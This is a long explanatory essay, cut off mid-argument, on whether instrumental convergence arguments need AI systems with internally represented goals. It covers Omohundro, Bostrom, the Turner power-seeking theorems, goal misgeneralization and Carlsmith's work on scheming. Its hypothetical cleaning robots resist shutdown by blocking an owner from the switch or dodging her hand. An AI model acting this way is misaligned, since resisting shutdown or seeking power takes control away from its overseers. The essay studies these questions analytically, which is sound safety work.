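# Whether instrumental convergence arguments require internally represented goals

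## The claim and three meanings of having a goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few means, such as survival and resources, serve most final goals, so most capable agents will seek them whatever their final goals are. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve something else. If the claim holds, people can predict part of what an advanced AI system will do without knowing its aims. For example, a chess-playing machine and a machine for curing disease would both, by default, resist shutdown and gather resources.

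It is less clear whether the claim covers the AI systems developers build. Most of these are neural networks, large arrays of numbers that a training process adjusts, and nobody writes a goal into them. Training might produce a network that encodes an aim and a way of planning toward it, or one with a large stock of learned reactions that happened to earn reward. Whether the argument for survival and resource-seeking applies to the second kind of network depends on what the argument assumes.

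### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the claim its first well-known statement in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standing example is a chess robot, which he discussed most fully in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. This one rewards only winning games against good players and doesn't mention survival or money. A future in which somebody has unplugged the robot contains no games, so it scores very low. A system that picks whatever action has the highest expected score will therefore form the subgoal of preventing the unplugging. The robot also needs computing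 power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it forms subgoals of getting both.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into a thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. (That inference is open to dispute, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) treats the two claims separately.) One of these things is survival. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can make the goal more likely by being around to act later. This gives it a reason to stay around, even if it places no value on its own existence. Another is resources, because mature technology could put space, time,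 matter and free energy to almost any use. Even an agent that cared only about one small region could use the surplus to compute better plans for the region and build defences around it. But Bostrom added that an agent may lose more than it gains by acquiring further resources if it has no easy way to gather them or is competing with equals.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though most people file one to avoid the trouble that would follow if they didn't. GreaterWrong's encyclopedia-style entry *Instrumental convergence* gives the similar example of airline passengers, who buy tickets because they expect the tickets to get them where they want to go, not because they enjoy buying them. In the original argument, then, an agent decides to seek survival and resources by calculating the consequences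 in each case. If a system doesn't make that calculation, any survival or resource-seeking behavior needs another explanation.

Bostrom was fairly explicit about how much calculation he had in mind. By intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he expected more intelligent agents to be likelier to recognize their instrumental reasons. Omohundro was looser. In the transcript of a talk on his paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he included any system that acts in the way most likely to accomplish some goal, whether its builders used neural nets, theorem provers or anything else. He allowed that builders might at first leave the goals implicit in an algorithm. But he thought that a system with at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions would work out its goals and make them explicit, so that later changes to its own code served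 them. This still requires prediction. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he extended the drives to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including insect hives and bacteria. A bacterium presumably has no model of a future in which it is dead. If the drives apply to it, "trying to accomplish something" must mean much less than it does for the chess robot, and the founding texts do not settle which meaning the argument requires.

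### What training leaves behind

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. In symbols, π(a | s) is the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. A trained network implements a policy by taking in a description of the situation and outputting probabilities over actions. A *reward function* assigns numbers to states of the world. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, at first more or less at random, and a program calculates the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that preceded high reward become more probable in similar situations. This cycle repeats many times.

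The reward function stays outside the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that once training has finished, the system's actions no longer depend on the training objective. The paper distinguishes what a system is optimized *to do* from what, if anything, it optimizes *for*. Its example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, though the cap itself does no searching. Similarly, someone who knows that engineers rewarded a network for clean floors still does not know whether the network contains a goal of clean floors.

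A system selected for some outcome may contain only heuristics. A *heuristic* here is a learned link from a kind of situation to a kind of action, such as "dirt on the left, turn left", that works without using predicted outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues describe plants this way. Evolution selected plants for reproductive success but left them with a set of heuristics, and nothing inside them aims at reproductive success. Human brains also do goal-directed planning, which lets people do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers.

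Training can also produce an agent that keeps its capabilities in situations unlike those of training but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, called *goal misgeneralization*. In one toy environment, the agent earned reward for opening boxes and used up one key per box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. During testing there were more keys than boxes, but the agent kept competently collecting keys, even though most of them had no box left to open. If the agent had bumped into walls, that would have been a failure of capability instead.

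A hypothetical maze from Hubinger and colleagues, in which every door during training happens to be red, illustrates the cause. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical reward on every training run, so the reward cannot determine which goal the agent learns, however long training lasts. Only a maze with blue doors and some other red object will show which one it learned.

Under the standard definitions, a network can pursue the wrong goal without representing any goal internally. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, and that its behaviour there be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other one. It explicitly does not require an internal representation of a goal. The key collector might have encoded "hold many keys" as a favoured outcome, or it might have a reflex toward key-shaped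 objects. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) suggests in a footnote that the difference may not matter, since a capable system that behaves this way is misaligned in practice whatever its representations. That seems right for behaviour that someone has already observed. But instrumental convergence is a prediction about behaviour nobody has seen yet, in situations that training did not cover, and there a reflex could easily produce different behaviour from a favoured outcome.

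### Searching, representing, and behaving as if

People who say that an agent "has a goal" can mean at least three things.

In the most demanding sense, having a goal means searching through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word *optimizer* for systems that do this. They insist that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, which behaviour alone does not establish. PlaNet, a reinforcement-learning agent from 2018, illustrates such a structure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how it works. At each moment, PlaNet estimates the current state from its observations and generates many possible sequences of actions over a fixed number of future steps. For each sequence, a learned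 transition model predicts the states that would follow, and a learned reward model estimates the reward in each state. PlaNet adds up the rewards and refines its plan toward the sequences with the highest totals.

An agent can also represent favoured outcomes without any explicit search. A system has a *represented goal* if it internally encodes favoured outcomes and its choice of actions depends on that encoding. A thermostat is about the simplest case. Its dial encodes a favoured temperature and the heating depends on the dial, but the thermostat never predicts the results of different actions and chooses among them. A network could similarly encode a target location and use a learned rule to go left when the target is on the left, so overwriting the encoding would make the agent go somewhere else.

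*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a behavioural test from psychology as evidence for a goal representation. A rat learns to find water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops running to the old spot after minimal retraining, its running depended on some representation of the water. If it keeps running there, it has a habit. The test does not show whether the rat ever compared one route with another.

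Representing a goal and searching over it are separate conditions, and each can occur without the other. The thermostat represents a goal but does no search. A route-finding app compares hundreds of routes to whatever address the user types in, but it has hardly any goal of its own, and between requests it has no destination. Even in PlaNet, which has both a represented goal and search, the two can vary independently. Ngo and colleagues observe that if the reward model is biased, improving the transition model could make matters worse, since the agent would then plan more competently toward the wrong outcome. Their phrase "planning towards internally-represented goals" combines the two conditions, covering a policy that consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. They allow that a single network could do this implicitly, with no separable parts,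 and they call the extent to which existing networks do so an important open question. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough structure to produce a coherent objective, though they acknowledge in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

A system can search and represent an objective and still not guard its off switch. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from the Utrecht research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes this objection to Omohundro. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess positions the program searches. The power plug is not in that space, so no amount of extra computing would lead the program to protect it. The essay calls such protection impossible by definition, which is fair for a program that can only consider moves on a board. The objection is much weaker against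 a system whose model of the world includes rooms, people and plugs, and the essay also raises the case of a wider search space. The objection still adds the condition that the agent's predictions must extend to the switch.

The least demanding meaning is the *as-if goal*, a goal that someone attributes to a system because it predicts the system's behaviour, without claiming anything about what is inside. Hubinger and colleagues call something close to this the behavioural objective, the objective that a perfect method for inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. They also point out that such an objective can be trivial, since a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of doing whatever a bottle cap does. An as-if goal is only informative when it is simpler than a list of the behaviour and predicts something that was not on the list.

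*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system. On this view, examining internal states doesn't solve the problem, since someone still has to decide what those states mean. By contrast, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies representations alongside behaviour. It treats success at a task as a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with a misaligned objective may behave well when good behaviour is useful to it. The border between represented and as-if goals may be blurry, as sceptics suggest, but two descriptions that fit a system equally well in training can still predict different behaviour afterwards.

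### A cleaning robot with an off switch

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a floor-cleaning robot, rewarding it for each patch of dirt it removes. The off switch is on the robot's back. Occasionally during training, someone reaches for the switch, always from the side of the room the robot has already cleaned, so the hand comes from behind and the remaining dirt lies ahead. Three training runs produce three robots.

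The *planner* has a model of the room. It predicts where several courses of action would lead, scores each by how clean the floor ends up, and picks the highest-scoring one. When a hand approaches from behind, continuing toward the dirt scores highest.

The *rule-follower* drives forward if there is dirt ahead, turns if there is dirt to the side, and goes to the charger if its battery is low. It predicts nothing and has no encoding of a clean floor. None of its rules concerns hands, so if somebody reaches for the switch while there is dirt ahead, it still drives forward.

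The *dodger* has the same rules, but it also drives away from anyone who reaches for the switch, without any representation of what the switch does. Whenever a person reached for the switch during training, driving away came just before the reward for the next patch of dirt, and in this run the training algorithm strengthened that response too.

Nobody can tell the three robots apart in the training room. They clean the same patches, go to the charger at the same battery level and move away from a hand reaching for them. The descriptions "it is trying to get the floor clean" and "it avoids being switched off" each predict the behavior of all three equally well.

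Now the company moves the switch to the wall by the front door and sells the robots. In one house, the owner walks toward the door while the floor is still half dirty, and the robot is closer to the door than she is. Does the planner's model include the fact that the wall switch stops it, and if so, does blocking her way score higher than continuing to clean? Does the rule-follower react to her at all? Is the dodger's habit triggered only by a hand near its own back, or by something general enough to include a hand near a wall? Would moving away from her protect anything now? The house also has a spare charger in a cupboard, which none of the robots has ever used. Which of them, if any, would look for it?

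## What the theorems prove about optimal policies

The best-known theorems about instrumental convergence assume nothing about an agent's internals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines which behaviour would earn the most reward under each possible reward function. It proves that in many environments with a shutdown state, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid that state and keep options open. The final version was published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

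If this result applied to the three cleaning robots, we could predict what they would do at the front door without examining their internals. Whether it applies depends mostly on whether their policies are optimal.

### States, discounting and value

The theorems concern a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, explained the theory informally in a blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, using Pac-Man as an example. In that example, the state is the game screen, and the agent sees all of it.

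A reward function R gives each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.5, a reward two steps ahead counts for a quarter of its size, while at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead still counts for about 35 percent. A constant reward of *r* at every step from now on adds up to *r*/(1 − γ), which is 10*r* at γ = 0.9.

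The *optimal value* of a state *s*, written V\*_R(*s*, γ), is the largest expected discounted total reward that any policy can collect from *s* onward. An optimal policy achieves this maximum from every state.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value measures how well an agent could do at one goal, so they average it over many reward functions, drawn from some probability distribution D:

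POWER_D(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*_R(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here E is the average over reward functions R drawn from D. The formula leaves out R(*s*), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front turns a discounted total into something like a reward per step. Without it, the totals would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. POWER is a property of a state, and calculating it involves no actual agent.

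The paper's running example has eight states. From the start state, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each side has an entry state and two other states, L1 and L2 on the left and R1 and R2 on the right. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but after a visit to L2 it has to return to L1 on the next step. On the right, it can stay in either R1 or R2 or move between them.

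Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. One draw averages 1/2, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. At a discount rate of 0.9, the factor in front of the formula is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9.

In the shutdown state, the agent collects the same reward forever under every policy. That reward is 1/2 per step on average, which adds up to 5. Subtracting the initial 1/2 leaves 4.5, and a ninth of that is 0.50.

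From R1, the agent can spend every later step in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, so it averages a reward of 2/3 (about 0.67) on each of those steps.

An agent at L1 should stay there if L1 has the higher reward. If L2 does, the best plan is to alternate, collecting L2's reward on odd-numbered steps, counting from the next step, and L1's reward on even-numbered ones. Either way, the odd-numbered steps bring the larger of the two rewards, 2/3 on average, and the even-numbered steps bring L1's reward, 1/2 on average. Discounting weights them in the ratio 1 to 0.9, so the result for L1 is (2/3 + 0.9 × 1/2)/1.9, or about 0.59.

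The ranking matches intuition, since the agent has no choice in shutdown, a restricted choice in L1 and a free one in R1. But the ranking depends on D: if D placed all the reward on the shutdown state, no state would have more power than shutdown. Turner's post describes the early version of the theory, which dealt with this by assuming that rewards were independent and identically distributed across states. The final version relies on symmetry instead.

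### What "most reward functions" means

If we exchange L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, the agent's two sensible plans from L1, staying and alternating, each become a plan it can follow from R1. From R1 the agent can also go to R2 and stay there, which has no counterpart on the left. In the paper's terms, the options at R1 contain a *copy* of the options at L1.

Now take any reward function R under which L1 has a higher optimal value than R1, and create a second one, R′, by exchanging the rewards in the same way. Then, leaving out γ:

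V\*_R′(L1) ≤ V\*_R(R1) < V\*_R(L1) ≤ V\*_R′(R1)

The middle inequality holds by assumption. The right one holds because, from R1, the agent can carry out the counterpart of its best plan from L1 for the same rewards. The left one holds because any plan from L1 under R′ has a counterpart from R1 under R. So every reward function that favours L1 has a partner that favours R1, and no two share a partner. For example, a reward of 1 in L1 and L2 and 0 elsewhere makes L1 worth 10 and R1 worth 0, and the exchange swaps those values.

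The pairing does not work in the other direction. If L2 has a reward of 0.8, R2 has 0.9 and every other state has 0, then R1 is worth 8.1 and L1 about 3.8. After the exchange, R1 is still worth more, at 7.2 to L1's 4.3 or so.

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions using *orbits*. The orbit of a reward function is the list of all the ways to shuffle its numbers among the states. For eight different numbers on eight states, it has 40,320 entries. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many entries strictly favour it as strictly favour the opposite. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, although an extra option such as staying in R2 rules out a tie in every orbit.

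The theorems count reward functions without estimating how likely each one is. A developer does not choose a shuffling at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find reward functions in the orbit that do not give an incentive for harmful power-seeking. That may well be right, but they do not prove it.

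### From power to avoiding shutdown

Optimal policies do not head for power by definition. The paper's appendix gives an example, with uniformly distributed rewards and a discount rate approaching 1, in which the state with more POWER is less likely to be the optimal choice. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, but north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3. The northern state gives access to everything the other one does and more, but going there is a detour for most reward functions.

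Turner and colleagues therefore had to prove separately that powerful options tend to be optimal. In the eight-state example, the exchange argument works for whole courses of action as well as for single states. It shows that going right is optimal for more reward functions than going left, whatever the discount rate. But few realistic environments contain such exact copies. The paper's main theorem requires less symmetry because it applies to an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an endless future, so only the agent's long-run destination matters. If one set of destinations contains a copy of another, ending up in the larger set is optimal for most reward functions.

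If an agent has several states in which it could remain forever, ending up in any particular one is suboptimal for most reward functions. Shutdown is one such state, and an agent that enters it can reach no others. Policies that are optimal for average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

The simplest illustration is a reward of 1 on a single state. In the eight-state example, the orbit of this reward function has eight entries, one for each state that could hold the reward. Shutting down is optimal if the reward is on the shutdown state, and avoiding shutdown is optimal if it is on L1, L2, R1 or R2. In the other three cases, the reward is on the start or an entry state, where the agent cannot remain, so the long-run average is zero whatever the agent does. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal in four of the five cases where the agent's choice affects the average. Turner's blog post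 has a similar count for a position in tic-tac-toe, with random rewards on the finished boards. One move keeps the game going and leaves five possible final boards, while five other moves each end it at once. If the agent gives future reward enough weight, the move that continues the game has a 50 percent chance of being optimal, and each of the others has a 10 percent chance.

In Pac-Man, dying early leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes possible. For most reward functions over game screens, avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for average reward over time, even though most of these functions are unlike the game's score.

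Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when γ is close to 1. They also say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power would mean disempowering others. Whether a means is useful also depends on the environment. In the blog post's example, someone has to travel quickly to a random point on Earth. Driving to the nearest airport is usually a good start, but not for someone with a private jet that can take off from anywhere.

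### Where the goal is in the proof

A policy in these theorems is a table with one action for each state. The reward function evaluates the table, which need not contain it. Someone could compute an optimal table and build a device that looks up the current state and performs the action listed there. The device would avoid shutdown exactly when the listed actions do, but it would have a goal only in the as-if sense, because it would work without search or a represented goal.

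The theorems require a policy to be optimal in every state, including states that never came up in training. They do not require internally represented goals, so they can apply to a lookup table.

Heuristics fitted to training states are not guaranteed to choose the optimal action in every state. Training adjusts a network according to what happens in the states it visits, and the network's behaviour elsewhere depends on how those adjustments generalise. Suppose we write a policy as a table that lists an action for each state, and training never reached ten of the states, each with four possible actions and a single best one. More than a million tables (4^10) match the optimal table in every training state and so earn the same reward in training, but only one is also optimal in the other ten states. A network does not fill in those ten rows at random, and good heuristics may get many of them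 right, but the theorems apply only if all ten are right.

The rule-follower is a cleaning robot that drives forward when there is dirt ahead. In the training room, its policy may be optimal for clean floors. In the customer's house, the owner walks toward the wall switch to shut it off while half the floor is still dirty. If blocking her would get the floor cleaner, an optimal policy would block her, but the rule-follower still drives forward. Its policy is then no longer optimal for clean floors, so the theorems imply nothing about whether it will resist shutdown.

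Looking for another reward function that makes the rule-follower optimal everywhere does not help, because every policy is optimal when all states have the same reward. An agent's optimality is informative only if there is independent reason to think the agent is optimal for a particular reward function, or at least for a nontrivial one.

Learning agents can also fall well short of optimality in environments where they have trained. The paper illustrates this with an environment that has five final states. Two are easy to reach by going left, and one is easy to reach by going right. The other two are also on the right, but each can be reached only by picking one particular action out of 10^(10^10). By the definition of POWER, the right side has more of it, because an optimal policy would pick the correct action. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find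 either action, so the left side is better for that agent. The paper compares this to a lottery, where some policy has you buying the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win.

Their remedy is to measure power by the best policy the agent knows. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts randomly at the start of this environment has a power of 1/2. One that can reach three of the final states has 3/4, and an optimal one has 5/6. This measure is more realistic, but applying it to a trained network requires knowing what the network has learned.

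Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to extend to trained agents, because reinforcement-learning research aims to bring learned policies closer to optimality. That is some reason to expect better performance on the tasks developers train for, but a weaker reason to expect optimal responses to a wall switch that no robot encountered in training. Later work tried to close this gap. Turner and the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument to decision procedures that are not optimal, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, studied how training affects the incentives.

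### Turner's case against his own application

The proofs do not mention search, but Turner at first described the agents he was worried about as searching. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described outcome-level maximization as an AI considering a range of outcomes it could bring about and working out which is best by a given rule. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he described an AI performing "a powerful search" for plans that score highly on the objective its designers specified. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The thesis also includes a scenario in which agents learn objectives that merely correlate with reward, so he was aware that a learned objective could differ from reward.

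Later in 2022, Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the training reward should not be treated as the trained agent's goal. The essay concerns *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which use reward to adjust a policy directly, without a learned model that predicts the results of actions. In these methods, reward strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded actions. Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reinforce an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the network is probably processing information about trash, so training strengthens links such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it", and has no particular tendency to strengthen links about the button. If the AI later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize it. An AI that had come to favour tidy rooms might even leave the button alone, since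 pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and draw the AI away from tidying.

Turner defines a *reward optimizer* by its choices, as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Turner claims that training will not generally produce such agents. An agent could meet this definition without representing reward or searching for it, so the argument is not just about whether the network contains a representation of reward.

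Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied the reward, as redness did in the maze with red doors. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement-learning algorithms eventually reach an optimal policy. This matters for the power theorems because, if the proofs applied to real training, the step from reward function to optimal policy would be sound. Turner's counterexample is an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that met the conditions of the proofs would eventually make you go there and take it. People can avoid this because they do not try everything. A real AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so the conditions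 for guaranteed optimality do not hold in the real world.

The argument is weaker outside the methods Turner had in mind. The PlaNet agent, for example, learns to predict reward and picks sequences of actions with high predicted totals, so it optimizes predicted reward, at least within its planning horizon. Turner thought his main lessons would carry over to model-based systems, but he was less sure of the details. In a 2025 addition, he conceded that he had overlooked the effect of pretraining on text. A language model may already be able to reason about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training could then strengthen that reasoning. He regards whether this happens as a question for experiments.

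The paper's conclusion includes a milder disclaimer that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner went much further on 16 May 2023, in a note at the top of his original blog post. He still called the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but also "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and he expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who had not absorbed the later essay. He put a similar warning on a follow-up post, adding that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal.

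### What still holds if Turner is right

The proofs still hold, and Turner does not suggest otherwise. But applying the theorem to the training reward does not establish how the trained network will behave.

The theorems still show that in environments where shutdown is one final state among many, more reward functions favour avoiding it than entering it. This supports Bostrom's claim that survival is useful for a wide range of goals, but he also claims that agents will therefore pursue it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes instrumental convergence as roughly the idea that many agents will find power conducive to their goals "and hence will pursue power". The step from usefulness to pursuit needs no further argument for an optimal policy, which by definition takes the best action. For a trained network, that step requires a reason to think that an action's usefulness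 makes the network tend to take it.

Search makes that connection in the planner, the cleaning robot that predicts and compares outcomes. The planner has its own ranking of outcomes, which may differ from the reward its developers used. If that ranking replaces R, the theorems describe what the best plans would tend to look like, and the planner will find such plans to the extent that its model is accurate and its search is good. Turner now thinks the theorems are informative about internal utility functions of this kind. But they don't give the probability that training will produce one ranking rather than another. A planner whose ranking puts great weight on letting people switch it off could be optimal and still leave the owner's path to the door clear.

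## The view that a represented objective is needed

On one view, we should expect instrumental convergence only from systems that represent the outcomes they favour and choose actions by predicting whether those actions will bring them about. The cleaning robots show why this view is appealing. If the usual charger in the customer's house breaks, the unused spare in the cupboard becomes useful to all of them. The planner can work out that a flat battery would leave the floor dirty and that the spare would prevent this, as long as its model of the house includes the cupboard, whereas the rule-follower will keep going to the broken charger.

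### The argument in steps

1. An agent pursues something as a means only if it chooses it because it predicts that this will help bring about an outcome it favours.
2. The cases that matter are new situations, in which training never rewarded the useful means.
3. In a new situation, learned links between situations and actions will not reliably pick out the useful means.
4. A system that encodes the favoured outcome and predicts consequences can pick out the useful means even if training never rewarded it.
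5. So, among trained networks, only those that plan toward a represented goal will reliably seek survival and resources wherever these are useful.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. It fits Bostrom's taxpayers, who file a return because of what would happen if they didn't. It also includes prediction, which connects an agent's reasons to what the agent does and which talk of "reasons" alone leaves out. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, starts from the common philosophical view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. On this view, someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up his umbrella if it has no holes. But an agent can have such a reason without ever noticing it, and then the reason won't affect what the agent does.

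But the definition also narrows the conclusion. The dodger drives away from a hand that reaches for its switch, which keeps it running even though it isn't pursuing survival as a means to an end. An owner who wants to turn it off may not care about the distinction. So the argument shows only that robots without goals won't use resistance to shutdown as a means to an end. It doesn't show that they are safe to switch off.

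Premise 2 is true of many particular acts, such as blocking the way to a wall switch, but less clearly true of broad kinds of act. Ngo and colleagues point out that many real-world tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them. The system might then come to pursue resources for their own sake, without having to rediscover that they are useful. The argument would then apply only to ways of getting resources that training did not cover.

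Premise 3 would be too strong if it meant that learned links fail whenever anything changes, because a learned response can spread well beyond the cases that produced it. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. Ngo and colleagues suggest that it had learned some representation of obedience that held across languages, though the example stands even if that explanation is wrong.

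A learned response spreads to situations that resemble those in training, whether or not it is useful there. A hand on a wall switch looks nothing like a hand on the robot's back, even though both can stop the robot. If the robot has learned to dodge hands near its body, it will flee from someone who wants to wipe it clean and ignore someone who is about to cut its power at the wall. Training could fix both mistakes by linking the response to anything that is about to stop the robot. But a robot that can recognise such things in general, however they would stop it, is already predicting consequences, as it must on this argument.

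### PlaNet at the front door

Premise 4 describes what Ngo and colleagues call planning towards internally-represented goals. In PlaNet, their example of explicit planning, the goals are the desirable outcomes that the reward model has learned to represent robustly.

Suppose the planner works like PlaNet, gets a reward of 1 for each patch of dirt it cleans, and can clean one patch per step. The owner will reach the wall switch after four steps. Blocking her takes three steps, during which the robot cleans nothing, and then she gives up. If the robot plans twelve steps ahead, it predicts a total reward of 4 for continuing to clean and 9 for blocking her, so it blocks her even though training never rewarded doing so.

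If the robot plans only six steps ahead, it leaves her alone, because carrying on still scores 4 and blocking scores 3. It also leaves her alone if it plans twelve steps ahead but its model doesn't include that the switch stops it, because carrying on then appears to score 12. So premise 4 is right about what a planner can do, but whether a planner does it depends on how far ahead it plans and what its model includes.

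PlaNet's parts are easy to tell apart because its designers built them separately. Designers can still choose whether to do this. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes three approaches: learning a policy directly from demonstrations without explicitly modelling the environment, learning a model of the environment that supports planning, and learning both together. A network without a separate model could still plan implicitly, and experiments on small agents have looked for signs of this.

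Ngo and colleagues' argument depends only on the forecast that networks will plan more over time. They expect developers to choose designs that can support planning because it is often an efficient way to use limited data and matters for tasks in which an early step affects a much later one. This account of the incentives is plausible, but we can't infer from it whether any particular network plans, or whether it does so when survival is at stake.

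Turner came to a similar position about the theorems. In an online exchange with Ngo, he had defended studying optimal policies as a simplified first step. Ngo objected that the goals an agent might learn are very different from the reward functions in the proofs. He suggested that training might be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at building a working planning module, so agents could do well on almost any reward function without developing convergent instrumental goals. Turner later added a note conceding that Ngo had been right to call optimal policies the wrong thing to think about, and saying that the theorems were of interest only for utility functions inside an agent that plans.

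### How tidy the goal has to be

PlaNet suggests a picture in which one part of the system holds the goal and the rest pursues it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this *clean* goal-directedness in his report *Scheming AIs*. A clean system has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", and changing what is in the slot redirects the whole engine. In *messy* goal-directedness, the pursuit of a goal emerges from a mix of heuristics, impulses and desires, each active in its own circumstances. This makes it hard to tell which parts are final goals, instrumental goals, beliefs or skills.

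Carlsmith relates this to the older idea of a "sphex-ish" system, named after a wasp known for its rigid routines. Such a system appears to pursue a goal but stops promoting it when its circumstances change a little. He thinks systems can be sphex-ish to different degrees, with humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason their way to a decent first attempt at a task they have never done before, but they also sometimes reach into the cookie jar without having decided to.

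More planning isn't always better. In Carlsmith's example, a bond trader with well-honed rules of thumb will often outperform one who reasons explicitly about every trade, even though the same rules would work badly in cryptocurrency. Every real system has limited computing power and experience, so he expects even somewhat superhuman AIs to remain sphex-ish to some extent, relying on such rules instead of planning.

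The argument for instrumental convergence requires that favoured outcomes and predicted consequences affect a system's choices in new situations. They can do this even when they are entangled with its other processes, so the lack of a separate component that stores goals is not a serious problem for the argument. Human minds are messy in this way, yet plenty of people seek money and power and try to stay alive. A hotel guest who smells smoke can look for a fire exit she has never used, even if the rest of her day runs on habit and no one could point to the part of her brain that holds her final goals.

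Instrumental convergence is a weaker prediction for agents whose values and skills are mixed together, because such an agent might see that a means is useful and still pursue it badly. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will get in his way.

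Success at a task may also require less goal-directedness than instrumental convergence does. Carlsmith discusses AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It adapts its play in ways that help it win but is brittle in other respects. It would need to be much more goal-directed to play well *because* it had calculated that doing so would give it power after training.

Carlsmith thinks that to talk of convergent instrumental goals is to attribute goals to models in a sense that licenses "strategic instrumental reasoning". He doesn't claim that this attribution is correct, and he lists confusion about goal-directedness, especially fixation on agents that look like perfect maximizers, among the most likely ways for the whole discussion of alignment to be misguided. So he accepts something like the conclusion of the numbered argument but is unsure which networks, if any, it covers.

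### Copying a planner without planning

The main objection is that a network that doesn't plan can learn to output what a planner would choose. Suppose the company records the planner at work in ten thousand houses and trains a second network to reproduce its choices. In some recordings, an owner walks toward a wall switch and the planner blocks her way. The second network may learn to block owners too, even if it has no encoding of a clean floor and never predicts anything.

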